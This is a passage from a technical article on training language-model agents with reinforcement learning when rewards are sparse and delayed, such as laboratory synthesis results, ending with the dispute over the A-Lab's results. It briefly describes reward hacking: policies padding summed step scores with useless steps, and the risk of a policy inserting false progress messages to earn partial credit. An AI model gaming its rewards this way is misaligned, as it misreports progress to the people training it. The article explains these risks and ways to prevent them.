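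*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives a related limit for an idealised model. If the success rate is ε, reliably estimating even one component of the gradient can take on the order of 1/ε attempts, or about 150 in this example.

The 0.7 percent figure applies when mistakes are independent and irreversible. Software agents can often notice a failed command and try again, so they do better than 0.7 percent. But a robot that has heated a powder with the wrong cycle usually has to start again with fresh powder.

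### Predicting the result along the way

A value function is a learned predictor of the final reward from the episode so far. The credit for an action can then be the change in the prediction after that action. Suppose the predicted chance of success is 20 percent at the start of a synthesis, rises to 45 percent when the agent picks its ingredients and falls to 10 percent when it sets the furnace too high. The experiment then fails. The choice of ingredients still gets +0.25, while the temperature gets −0.35 and the final step gets −0.10. These add up to −0.20, the difference between the actual result and the first prediction.

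PPO, the older method that GRPO simplified, uses a value function to predict the final reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) names PPO as the main exception to the usual practice of giving every token the same signal. A setting in PPO controls how much the update relies on these predictions. At one extreme, the advantage is the final reward minus the prediction made just before the action. Prediction errors then add noise but don't bias the average update. In the toy case, even a perfect predictor would remove only the noise from earlier choices, which halves the number of episodes needed on average. At the other extreme, the advantage is the change between successive predictions, as in the synthesis example. One episode would then be enough with a perfect predictor, but any systematic error in the predictions would also go into the update.

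The hardest part is training the predictor. *GraphHCA* (2026) notes that this takes a lot of computation at the scale of a language model, and Zhang adds that the predictor must reduce thousands of tokens to one reliable number. Some variants suit laboratories better than others. ArCHer trains its predictor on stored episodes, so a laboratory can keep using data from old experiments. SWEET-RL gives the predictor information that the policy doesn't get, such as the correct answer and the rest of the episode. A laboratory could similarly give the predictor furnace logs or later measurements, but it couldn't provide the correct answer for an undiscovered material because nobody knows it.

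RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced in 2018, moves the reward itself to earlier steps. It trains a sequence model to predict an episode's total reward from the part completed so far. The reward for step t is the change in that prediction:

c_t = R̂(steps 1 to t) − R̂(steps 1 to t − 1)

One late reward becomes a series of earlier ones. RUDDER predates reinforcement learning on modern language models, but Zhang traces several newer methods to it. SPA-RL, for example, uses a small network to estimate progress towards the goal on a scale from 0 to 1, and rewards each step by the increase in that estimate. The network takes little compute to run, but it still has to learn from completed episodes, and at a success rate of 0.7 percent, very few of those would be successes.

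Incomplete records can mislead any of these predictors. Zhang proves that a text record of actions and results may not even show whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a technician heats damp powder for longer than dry powder, doesn't record the dampness, and every sample succeeds. Long heating might be safe for both powders while short heating would have ruined the damp one, or short heating might be safe for both while long heating would have ruined the dry one. The records would be identical either way. More data of the same kind wouldn't show which is true, even if the technician recorded the dampness. Assigning heating times at random would, because some damp powder would then get short heating and some dry powder would get long heating.

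### Scoring the steps themselves

A process reward scores an intermediate step directly. In maths, a person or a model can often check whether one line follows from the previous one. Math-Shepherd, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, avoids human labels by having a model finish the solution several times from each step. It marks the step as correct if enough continuations reach the right answer.

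Few steps in a longer task are so easy to judge. The value of a search query depends on what the search returns, and the value of an experiment that rules out a hypothesis may become clear only much later. Zhang describes a compromise in which programs check the turns they can, such as calculations and database queries, and a language model judges the rest. Laboratories can also check some steps without a language model's judgment. Software can reject a plate design that exceeds a well's volume, and X-ray diffraction can identify an unwanted compound before the final test. Neither check shows whether the finished material will have the desired property.

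A policy can also exploit step scores. If the training procedure adds them up, the policy can raise its total by inserting safe, useless steps. A method called PURE values a solution by the lowest score among its remaining steps, so these extra steps can't compensate for an error.

### Comparing attempts that reach the same point

GRPO compares whole attempts, but some newer methods compare individual turns in the same way. GiGPO finds states that several attempts at a task reached, then compares how those attempts turned out. Suppose six of eight attempts at a household task reach the same spot in front of a closed fridge. If the attempts that open it succeed more often than those that walk away, opening the fridge gets extra credit. This requires no extra attempts or second model.

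This approach requires states that recur and enough attempts at each. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough*, show that an action tried only once or twice can get far too much credit for a lucky success, which makes training oscillate in its later stages. To correct this, they group equivalent actions and shrink estimates based on few examples. Other methods mix in some of the whole-episode advantage as a safeguard. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the mixture for each turn based on how improbable the response was under the policy, while *Gated-BEPO* (2026) uses confidence in the turn-level estimate.

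In a text-based simulator, two states match if their descriptions are the same, but two batches of powder are never identical, so researchers would have to decide which differences to ignore. Every difference they ignore adds noise to the comparison.

### Starting near the end

A curriculum can make success common by starting episodes close to the goal. In the 500-step example, a policy that starts with 50 steps left succeeds 61 percent of the time. Once the policy completes those steps reliably, training moves the starting point earlier. Song and colleagues cite several methods that do this for language models by revealing the first part of an expert's solution and letting the policy finish it.

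Starting each attempt partway along a known path to the goal makes the reward easier to reach and easier to credit to the right steps, because fewer choices separate the start from the reward. But this requires knowing such a path and being able to set up the environment partway along it. A chemistry laboratory could buy or prepare an intermediate compound and train the model on only the last stages of a synthesis. It would need a fresh portion of the intermediate for every attempt, and it wouldn't know which intermediate to prepare if nobody had made the target compound before.

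In his Interconnects essay, Lambert suggests the less demanding approach of carefully selecting the first training examples. He expects good examples to improve performance but doubts whether they would also serve as a starting point for large-scale reinforcement learning.

### Branching from a saved state

The most direct way to measure a step's contribution is to compare runs of the task that start just before the step with runs that start just after it. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called PROVER. A separate language model first compares a successful attempt with the failed ones in its group and picks out up to four consecutive turns that may have made the difference. The current policy then finishes the task eight times from the saved state before those turns and eight times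 from the state after them.

If two of the eight attempts from the earlier state succeed and five of the eight from the later state do, the estimated contribution of the turns between them is 5/8 − 2/8, or 0.375. PROVER adds this difference to the ordinary GRPO advantage for the tokens in those turns, but only if it is positive. The language model only selects which turns to test, so a poor selection wastes computing but doesn't directly reward a bad action.

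Software can copy a state as often as needed, so the simulated business described earlier can restart from a saved day. A laboratory can't return a heated powder to its earlier condition. It could divide a batch before an important step and treat the portions differently, but PROVER chooses which turns to branch from only after the results are known, so the laboratory would have to keep spare portions from every stage. Branching would also add a second wait for results. At three days per result, 100 updates would take 600 days instead of 300.

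Zhang warns that even software copies can be imperfect. A web page may have changed, and giving a model the same text again doesn't always restore its exact internal state. Zhang therefore recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to measure how much their results vary.

### How the methods compare

Zhang declines to rank methods across papers because the papers use different models, tasks and budgets. Jung and colleagues provide one of the most useful comparisons. They tested seven training methods on the same two small models. The tasks were a text-based household simulator (ALFWorld), a simulated online shop (WebShop) and question answering with a search engine. Each model received 100 updates.

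| Method | What determines the credit | Average score, 2-billion-parameter model | Average score, 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Final result of the whole attempt | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with extra attempts | The same, with as many attempts as PROVER | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| GiGPO | Results after repeated states | 55.5 | 59.9 |
| SPO-tree | Branches in a fixed tree | 42.4 | 60.4 |
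| SPO-chain | Continuations from fixed points along an attempt | 50.5 | 60.6 |
| CriticSearch | A language model's judgement of each action | 54.3 | 62.3 |
| PROVER | Continuations around a selected group of turns | 59.4 | 64.4 |

More precise credit didn't reliably produce a better policy. Apart from PROVER, only CriticSearch beat GRPO by more than two points, and only for the larger model. SPO-tree was almost 12 points worse than GRPO for the smaller model. The choice of turns also mattered. When Jung and colleagues replaced the turns the language model chose with random ones, PROVER averaged 59.7 for the larger model, slightly below GRPO.

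PROVER's advantage of four to five points is promising, but its developers ran the comparison. The reported spread comes from three evaluation runs, so it doesn't show how much results would vary if training were repeated. ALFWorld and WebShop attempts also take only about 5 to 20 turns, according to Zhang. *Self-Credit* (2026) covers longer research tasks and adjusts credit using the model's own summaries of successful and failed attempts. None of these experiments used physical equipment, and PROVER depends on restoring saved states.

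### Learning from more than the score

An environment often returns information that the reward leaves out, such as an error message, a measurement or a description of what went wrong. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, the model tries a task, receives this feedback, writes a reflection on how to improve, and tries again with the reflection in its prompt. The reflection receives the same reward as the second attempt. Finally, training teaches the model to produce successful second attempts from the original prompt alone, so it no longer needs the feedback or the reflection.

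The researchers tested two small models on two grid puzzles, FrozenLake and Sokoban, and on a question-answering task with a search tool. They didn't tell the models the rules of the puzzles and gave a reward only for solving them. The standard method, GRPO, got ten attempts per task, while the new method got five first attempts and five second attempts.

| Task and model | Standard training | Full method | Retry without a written reflection |
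|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Sokoban, Olmo3-7B | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| FrozenLake, Qwen3-4B | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| FrozenLake, Olmo3-7B | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA, Olmo3-7B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The paper reports gains of up to 81 percent in multi-step environments and 11 percent in tool use. These are absolute differences on a 0-to-1 scale, so 81 percent means a rise of 0.81. Both gains come from Qwen. Olmo gained 0.16 on Sokoban and 0.03 on HotpotQA, so the benefit depends heavily on the model. For Qwen on Sokoban, a second attempt with a generic instruction to improve accounted for 0.53 of the 0.81 gain.

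In a laboratory, the second attempt couldn't start until the first result arrived. As with branching, this would double the waiting time per update unless other work filled that time.

Song and colleagues study written feedback more directly. A large model, Qwen3-235B, criticises answers from a much smaller one, Llama-3.1-8B, which then revises them. Ordinary multi-turn training made the revisions better but did little to improve first attempts on most tasks. The researchers therefore tested two ways to teach the small model to answer well without the criticism.

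The first method, self-distillation, trains the model to produce the revised answer directly from the original question. Each revision's advantage is its score minus the average score of the first attempts. If all the revisions are right and a quarter of the first attempts were, each revision gets an advantage of 0.75. GRPO would compare the revisions with one another and give each an advantage of zero. The second method, feedback modelling, trains the model to predict the criticism. This gives the model information to learn from at every token of the criticism, even when the answer earned no reward.

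On a logic puzzle called Knights and Knaves, GRPO reached an accuracy of 0.373, self-distillation 0.802 and feedback modelling 0.880. The gains on maths were much smaller. After training on one dataset, the three methods scored 0.526, 0.548 and 0.567 on MATH500, a set of maths problems. Self-distillation did worse when the researchers replaced the criticism with a statement of whether the answer was correct, so the content of the criticism mattered. Some of the improvement may still reflect knowledge passed from the larger model to the smaller one. In new areas of science, there may be no stronger model to explain why an experiment failed.

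*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model without rewards, starting from expert demonstrations. At each step of a demonstration, the model also tries some actions of its own, and the environment returns what happens next. One version of the method trains the model to predict these outcomes before training it to imitate the expert. Another has the model compare the outcomes and explain why the expert's action was better, then trains it on the explanation.

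Both versions beat plain imitation for all three models in all eight test environments. On ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments, the second version raised one model's success rate from 54.7 to 68.0 percent. The largest gain was 18.4 points on WebShop, while gains in search-based question answering ranged from 0.6 to 3.3 points. When the researchers then applied GRPO in three of the environments, the models with early experience scored higher than those trained only by imitation beforehand. GRPO without any prior training on the task performed worst and was unstable.

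Trying alternatives at the same step requires returning to it, which is easy only in software. A model can learn to predict outcomes without such comparisons, because every completed laboratory step provides a record of a situation, an action and what followed. It could therefore learn from measurements taken during a failed synthesis.

A failed experiment can also count as a success at a different goal. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* cites hindsight experience replay, an earlier method that relabels an unsuccessful attempt with the goal it did achieve. A recipe that failed to make one compound may be a good recipe for another, which X-ray diffraction can often identify. Relabelling would give the model some successes to learn from when the original target is out of reach, though it may learn little from them about the material the laboratory wanted.

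### Will simple outcome rewards win again?

Lambert recalls in Interconnects that researchers once expected to scale up training on maths and code with process reward models, but simpler methods prevailed. He asks whether these methods will "even work at all" on tasks with sparser feedback.

There is a good argument for giving every step in an attempt the same advantage, based on the final score. This shared advantage is noisy, but the noise averages out over more attempts. A process reward that systematically favours the wrong steps will keep favouring them however many attempts the developers collect. Jung and colleagues' results also show that a more elaborate method can easily do no better than GRPO, or do worse.

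The argument depends on attempts that are easy to run in large numbers. DeepSeek's R1-Zero was trained on more than five million attempts, about a hundred times the 51,200 in the laboratory budget above. Physical measurements also add noise. In the toy case, measurement error as large as the natural spread of the rewards would double the number of episodes needed. Lambert adds that harder problems tend to allow fewer parallel attempts and retries, and that sparser rewards make it easier for training to reinforce unwanted intermediate behaviour without anyone noticing.

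Credit assignment isn't a severe problem for a physical task such as a recipe with ten influential choices, where 512 trials would give a clear signal about each choice. Simple outcome rewards will probably be enough for such tasks if the policy already succeeds fairly often. They look much less promising for a complete research project with hundreds of decisions, because a laboratory can't collect enough results to average out the noise and can't branch from saved states to reduce it. Such a project is better suited to value functions trained on old experiments and to models that predict intermediate measurements. The final measurement can still be the reward, and the predictions reduce how many final measurements the policy needs to learn.

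## What happens to training while results are pending?

No method can assign credit for an experiment until its result arrives. If that takes three days, the developer can leave the model unchanged until then or keep updating it on other results. If the developer waits each time, 100 updates take 300 days, as calculated earlier. Updating in the meantime is faster, but when each result arrives, the model is no longer the same as the one that proposed the experiment.

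### How old is a 72-hour result?

Suppose training updates the model once an hour. Version 100 proposes a recipe, and the measurement comes back 72 hours later, when the current model is version 172. The episode is now stale, with a lag of 72 updates. The measurement is still correct, because a recipe gives the same material whichever version proposed it. But version 172 may be much more or less likely to propose that recipe than version 100 was, so episodes like this one no longer show how well the current model performs.

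If the laboratory supplies all the training data, the lag depends on its speed as well as the delay:

lag in updates = d × r / N

Here d is the delay, r is the rate at which the laboratory completes trials and N is the number of trials per update. OpenAI and Ginkgo's laboratory would take 2.6 days to supply 512 trials, and the reaction takes 20 hours, so the lag would be about a third of an update. Hourly updates of 512 trials with a 72-hour delay would need 36,864 trials in progress at once, slightly more than the OpenAI and Ginkgo project completed in six months. A long lag is more likely when one model trains on several kinds of task. If maths and code tasks supply enough data for an update every hour, a laboratory result that takes 72 hours will be 72 versions old, even if the laboratory tests only a few samples a day.

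A laboratory with room for 36,864 trials at once could use up the earlier budget of 51,200 in about a week. But the original model would propose the first 72 of the 100 batches, because no result arrives before hour 72. The other 28 batches would come from versions trained only on the original model's trials. Only the last 28 of the 100 updates would use results from these revised proposals.

### Reweighting old episodes

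Importance weighting corrects for changes in the policy since the episodes were run. Suppose the old policy chose a low furnace temperature half the time, and the current one chooses it 80 percent of the time. Each old low-temperature episode gets a weight of 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each high-temperature episode gets 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. With five old episodes of each kind, the low-temperature ones have a total weight of 8 and the high-temperature ones have a total of 2, which matches the current policy's 80/20 split.

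For a whole episode, the weight is

w = π(episode) / μ(episode)

where π is the current policy and μ is the version that acted. A language model's probability of writing an episode is the product of its probabilities for each token, so w is also a product of one ratio per token. If every ratio is 1.0001, a million tokens give 1.0001^1,000,000, which is about e^100, or 3 × 10^43. If every ratio is 0.9999, the weight is about e^−100. The first episode would overwhelm all the others in its batch, and the second would have no effect.

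Real ratios fall on both sides of 1 and partly cancel, but the spread of the weights still grows with length. Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025), in *PipelineRL*, measure the damage with the effective sample size:

ESS = (w_1 + … + w_N)² / (N × (w_1² + … + w_N²))

The effective sample size, as a fraction of the N episodes, is 1 when all episodes have the same weight and 1/N when a single episode has all the weight. Suppose the per-token probability ratios vary independently and typically differ from 1 by one percent. With many episodes, the effective sample size is then about 0.9 for episodes of 1,000 tokens, 0.37 for 10,000, 0.00005 for 100,000 and e^−100 for a million. Importance weighting could therefore work for a short synthesis recipe, but it would be useless for a research project with a million tokens.

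The ratios differ slightly from 1 even without any delay, because the software that generates text and the software that trains the model compute different probabilities. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) raised the estimated ceiling on a model's success rate from 0.52 to 0.61 by using higher numerical precision in the final layer.

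### Trading bias for stability

Practical methods avoid the very large product by changing or discarding some of the weights. This makes updates more stable, but their average is no longer the correct update for the current policy.

| Correction | What it does | Bias it introduces |
|---|---|---|
| Per-token weights | Multiplies each token's update by that token's ratio alone | Ignores changes in how likely the earlier tokens were |
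| Clipping | Stops reinforcing or discouraging a token after its probability has moved far enough in that direction | Loses tokens on which the policy has changed most |
| Truncation | Caps large weights but keeps the tokens | Undercounts choices that have become much more likely |
| Masking | Removes tokens with extreme ratios | Learns nothing from those tokens |

GRPO combines the first two corrections. Suppose an old version of the model generated a token with probability 0.10 and the experiment succeeded. With the usual limit of 20 percent, the token stops contributing to training once the current policy gives it a probability above 0.12. After 72 updates on other episodes, its probability may already be above 0.12, so the model would learn nothing about that token from the laboratory result.

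The bias from per-token weights is easier to overlook. Even if the current policy would never choose the ingredients in an old episode, the furnace temperature chosen for them can still get full weight. Part of the update then trains the policy on a situation it never reaches.

CISPO, which Khatri and colleagues tested, truncates per-token weights, so even a token with a very large ratio still contributes. Agarwal describes masking at Periodic Labs that usually removes fewer than 0.02 percent of tokens. This masking targets the mismatch between the generation and training software, so the figure doesn't show how much masking a three-day delay would require.

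### Training without stopping

Developers first had to deal with stale data because language models finish some answers much sooner than others. In conventional training, all the processors generate a batch of answers and then train on it, which leaves many idle while the longest answers finish. PipelineRL generates and trains at the same time. After every update, the generating processors pause briefly to load the new weights, then continue their half-written answers. One answer may therefore come from many versions of the model, with the oldest version generating its first tokens.

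Piché and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems with 128 processors. PipelineRL reached the same reward about twice as fast as conventional training with 32 updates per batch, although the researchers partly estimated the conventional method's speed from smaller runs. Some of PipelineRL's tokens came from a version of the model about 50 updates old, but most were newer, so the effective sample size was similar to that of conventional training with only 8 updates per batch.

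Updating a model's weights while it is writing an answer can improve the rest of the answer, but it can't change a recipe once the powder is in the furnace. Piché and colleagues accept that with enough computing power, the delay in feedback from the environment will limit how fast the model learns.

AReaL, another asynchronous system, limits how far the policy can get ahead of its data, according to *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026). *Prosperity Before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) explains that, for clipping, AReaL also compares the current policy with a more recent version than the one that produced the episode.

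Khatri and colleagues' study, which produced a training method called ScaleRL, is the largest public comparison of such choices, at more than 400,000 GPU-hours. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each run:

R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute used, R_0 is the starting success rate, and A is the success rate the run would eventually approach. C_mid is the compute needed for half the gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve distinguishes methods that learn faster from methods that eventually reach a higher success rate.

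PipelineRL mostly made learning faster. Maximum lags of four and eight updates worked equally well, and the researchers chose eight. The paper's main text says that PipelineRL and conventional training reach similar ceilings, but an appendix says that the choice between them does change the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues' conference slides list PipelineRL under efficiency. The final tests support the slides, because replacing PipelineRL in the full method changed the ceiling by no more than the 0.02 margin of error. In early tests, CISPO had a much higher ceiling than DAPO, a variant of GRPO with looser clipping, but this difference also fell within the margin of error once the other improvements were in place.

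These lags were short in clock time. The first 1,000 updates took about 1,500 GPU-hours on 80 GPUs, or 68 seconds per update, so a lag of eight updates lasted about nine minutes. At that speed, a result that took 72 hours would arrive about 3,840 updates late.

### How stale can data be before learning fails?

Zheng and colleagues tested much longer lags by storing each batch and training on it only after a fixed number of updates. They used each episode once, which separated the effect of old data from the effect of repeated data. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model with GRPO, accuracy fell and learning slowed as the lag rose from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 updates.

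The researchers then removed clipping. With a lag of 256, the model at first learned much faster than with clipping, sometimes as fast as with fresh data, but then collapsed. The old data evidently still contained useful information that clipping had been discarding. In an analysis of 90 million tokens, those whose probabilities had changed most, which clipping was most likely to remove, tended to be ones where the model had been unsure what to write next. Such tokens often mark important choices, so they are useful to learn from, but they also cause the most instability.

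The researchers' method, M2PO, averages the squared logarithm of the ratios over a batch. It removes the most extreme tokens until this average falls to 0.04, which corresponds to a typical change of about 20 percent in a token's probability. At a lag of 256, M2PO cut the share of removed tokens from 1.22 to 0.06 percent. Its accuracy matched that of training on fresh data across six models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters.

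A later paper, *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026), reports that M2PO peaked and then declined at a lag of only 32 updates. GEPO, another method for old data, collapsed intermittently in the same test. These results suggest that M2PO's tolerance of 256 updates depends on the model and settings. They don't refute the earlier result, because the paper tests only two small models and proposes a competing method.

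Song, Xu and colleagues show that the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, matters as much as the lag. They trained two small Llama models with plain GRPO, and every 8, 16 or 32 updates they replaced the copy that generated the data with the latest version. Each time this interval doubled, the largest stable learning rate roughly halved. At an interval of 32, training collapsed after 320 updates with a learning rate of 10^−7 but was still stable after about 1,400 with 8 × 10^−8. Some unstable runs improved for a while before they failed, so early progress didn't mean that a setting was safe.

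A developer could therefore tolerate a longer lag by making smaller updates. If the rule continued to hold, a constant lag of 72 would require a learning rate of around 2 × 10^−8, about a fiftieth of the rate in the PipelineRL experiments. A laboratory that can make only 100 updates would barely change the model at that rate.

The table converts the main results into hours, both at one update an hour and at the 68 seconds per update in the ScaleRL study.

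| Lag in updates | At one update an hour | At 68 seconds an update | Finding on maths tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 hours | 9 minutes | As good as a lag of 4 in the ScaleRL study |
| About 32 | 32 hours | 36 minutes | Plain GRPO collapses unless updates are small; M2PO declines in one comparison |
| About 64 | 64 hours | 1.2 hours | Conventional training with 64 updates per batch diverges in Piché and colleagues' test |
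| 256 | 10.7 days | 4.8 hours | M2PO matches fresh data; GRPO learns more slowly and less well |

On the hourly schedule, a 72-hour delay falls within the range that Zheng and colleagues tested. At the ScaleRL study's training speed, the same delay would require a method that tolerates a lag 15 times longer than the longest in the table. Delays can also cause problems for software agents at that speed. Zheng and colleagues mention coding attempts that take more than 100 minutes, enough time for about 89 updates.

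Agarwal, who also worked on ScaleRL, said in 2026 that training systems with high resilience to "very stale, off-policy samples" are key for Periodic Labs to get enough throughput from simulations and physical laboratories. His statement describes what the company needs but doesn't show that it has solved the problem.

### When quick results crowd out slow ones

Experiments often take different amounts of time, and training can start to favour the quick ones. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, found this with a model that writes programs for data-science competitions. Each program trains a predictor, and the predictor's score on held-out data is the reward. In a competition to predict which online requests for a free pizza succeeded, standard training settled on logistic regression, a simple method that ran in under a second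 and scored 0.64, although a slower random-forest program scored 0.65.

Yang and colleagues explain the drift by counting how often each kind of program finishes. If the policy chooses action x with probability π(x) and the action takes time Δt_x, they expect a training period of length T to produce about

n_x = π(x) × T / Δt_x

results from that action. If the policy is equally likely to choose a one-second program and a 100-second program, the first gets 100 times as many updates. The researchers therefore multiply each update by the program's running time, which cancels Δt_x. To keep the updates from becoming too large, they divide the running time by the batch average.

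This is another importance weight, but it corrects for which results arrive rather than which version produced them. The researchers prove that it restores the right direction for the update if results arrive in inverse proportion to their duration. That happens if each action gets a share of machine time equal to its probability. If a machine instead finishes each action before choosing another, it completes both kinds of program equally often, and weighting by duration would wrongly favour slow actions.

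A laboratory should therefore check for this bias toward quick experiments before correcting it. The risk is greatest if the laboratory starts more experiments than it needs and updates on the first ones to finish, as Yang and colleagues' training loop does with programs. If slow experiments always miss the deadline, reweighting can't correct the bias because there are no slow results to weight. Even if every experiment finishes, the quick ones return results first, and the policy may shift away from slow experiments before any of their results arrive.

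The correction raised the best scores by an average of 3.85 percent over PPO. In the pizza task, the model later found slower gradient-boosting programs that scored 0.67, compared with 0.62 without the correction. Average running times still fell during training because good programs tended to be fast.

Two other changes made a larger difference. One was partial credit. Without it, a program that failed while saving its answers got the same score as one that couldn't load the data. The researchers used a frozen copy of the original model to insert messages into each program that reported progress, such as loading the data or training the predictor. Programs that failed completely scored −10, and each of seven possible messages added 0.1. Valid programs got their real score, generally between −1 and 1, so a program could never score as high by printing messages as by solving the task. Freezing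 the copy kept the policy from learning to insert false messages. Partial credit raised the best scores by 22 percent over PPO.

The other change was to ask the model, in half of its attempts, to improve an earlier program. This added 8 percent on average, but three-quarters of the gain came from a single task, classifying leaves.

With all three changes, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger 2024 model that was only prompted, on eight of 12 tasks. The average improvement was 22 percent. The comparison may overstate the trained model's advantage, because its training reward was its score on the same held-out data used for the comparison. Each task also needed its own training run of one to three days on eight GPUs. The study is good evidence that a small model can learn from rewards that take seconds or minutes, but it doesn't test delays of days.

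### A few large batches

A developer can keep the lag short by making several updates on each large batch before starting the next. With the earlier 30-day schedule of ten batches of 5,120 trials, the developer could still make 100 updates of 512 trials each, because an update takes far less time than a batch of experiments. The last update on each batch would use data from a model only nine versions old.

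| Schedule for 51,200 trials with three-day results | Total time | Trials in progress at once | Longest lag | Rounds of new proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 batches, one update each | 300 days | 512 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 batches, ten updates each | 30 days | 5,120 | 9 | 10 |
| A new batch every hour | 7 days | 36,864 | About 72 | About 2 |

In Piché and colleagues' maths experiments, 8 or 16 updates per batch made no visible difference to how much the model learned from each answer, so ten should be fairly safe. Larger batches may also help in their own right. In the ScaleRL study, increasing the batch from 768 to 2,048 attempts raised the estimated ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, although reaching half the gain took about four times as much computing.

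Continuous updating would save no time on the same equipment if every trial took three days. A laboratory with room for 5,120 trials at once could start a batch of 512 every 7.2 hours and would finish after 33 days. Continuous updating is more useful when experiments vary in length, or when a machine can prepare only a few samples at a time and would otherwise sit idle.

Training for much longer on each expensive batch reintroduces staleness. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports lower accuracy for three standard methods as the number of updates per batch rises from 4 to 16. *BAPO* (2025) finds that models trained with GRPO lose variety in their choices faster when the data are older. This loss of variety would be a serious drawback for a laboratory with only ten chances to try something new.

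Better methods may allow more reuse of old data. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces collapse to tokens in below-average attempts, specifically those tokens that the current policy has already become unlikely to write. Training keeps lowering their probability, and the damage comes from the text after them. *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) makes 24 updates on each batch without instability. Its weights compare the old policy with a fixed target, so they don't grow as the current policy changes. The experiments use diffusion models, which don't write text strictly from left to right, so the method may not work for ordinary language models. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) proposes an algorithm designed for old data from the start.

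Simpler forms of offline learning did poorly in Yang and colleagues' tests. On the pizza task, the untrained model scored 0.60. Training it to imitate its own best programs gave 0.62 at most, compared with 0.66 for reinforcement learning with new attempts. None of the three other offline methods they tried matched reinforcement learning either. A model can learn from a stored batch which of its past choices worked, but the batch contains no results for the new choices it would make next. Large batches therefore work best with a modest number of updates before the next set of experiments. They also let slow experiments finish before the model changes, which removes the bias towards quick ones, but the whole laboratory then has to wait for the slowest experiment.

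## How should a physical result be turned into a reward?

Researchers have to turn an experiment's measurement into a reward before they can use it for training. They must decide what to measure, how to interpret the reading and what counts as success. The disputed results of the A-Lab, the automated laboratory in Berkeley, show how much these decisions matter.

### From a powder to a score

The A-Lab tries to make compounds that calculations predict to be stable, such as Sn2Sb2Pb4O13, an oxide of tin, antimony and lead. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure. A machine weighs out powdered ingredients and mixes them with ethanol for nine minutes. A furnace then holds the dried mixture at the chosen temperature for four hours. Robots grind the product and put it in an X-ray diffractometer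 for an eight-minute scan.

The scan records how strongly the powder scatters X-rays at each angle. Each compound adds its own set of peaks, and the peaks often overlap. A neural network identifies the compounds that best explain the pattern. A second program performs a Rietveld refinement, which adjusts the compounds' structures and proportions until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. The refinement gives the percentage by weight of each compound. If the target makes up more than half of the product, the A-Lab stops looking for a better recipe. A training run could use the same rule to give a reward of 1.

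That reward depends on the instrument, the software, the threshold and the definition of the target.

Even a perfect reading of the X-ray scan could hardly show whether the A-Lab had made this compound or a similar one. In the predicted structure, tin and antimony atoms each have their own positions. Chemists have known since the 1980s of a material with the same elements in nearly the same structure, but with the tin and antimony mixed at random. The two metals scatter X-rays almost identically, so the two materials produce nearly the same pattern, as Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) show in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*.

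The refinement program adds errors of its own. Szymanski and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reducing the mismatch between the two patterns in few steps, according to the paper's supplement. They used eight training patterns, all from samples of a single compound, Li2MnO3. In a test on three mixtures of two other compounds, the program gave reasonably accurate proportions. But a close match doesn't prove that a structure is correct, because different structures can produce the same pattern.

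Leeman and colleagues call the 50 percent threshold anomalous in solid-state chemistry, where researchers normally want a nearly pure sample before they claim a new material. The threshold also treats 51 and 95 percent as the same result, which a graded reward would not do.

The definition of the target matters most here. Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of a target as a success, because the database they used can represent only ordered structures. The tin and antimony sample is a success by that definition, but a failure if the goal is a new material. Leeman and colleagues point out that it belongs to the same family as Naples yellow, a pigment whose tin-containing variants the ancient Egyptians used.

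### The dispute over the A-Lab's results

In November 2023 the team reported making 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days, according to Chemistry World (2024). Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon publicly criticised the analysis. Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the project, replied in December with more data, which VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* describes as evidence that the compounds had the right ingredients. Ceder accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

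Evidence about a material's ingredients can't show how its atoms are arranged, and this became the main issue in March 2024, when Leeman, Palgrave and others published their full analysis. They concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found at least one problem with 35 of the 36 compounds that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes.

| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
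|---|---|
| The calculated pattern matches the measured one too poorly to support the claim | 18 |
| The structure used for the match differs from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows the predicted ordering, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The identification is correct, but the compound is already known | 3 |

The critics had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs for their reanalysis, and they didn't claim that their own fits were definitive.

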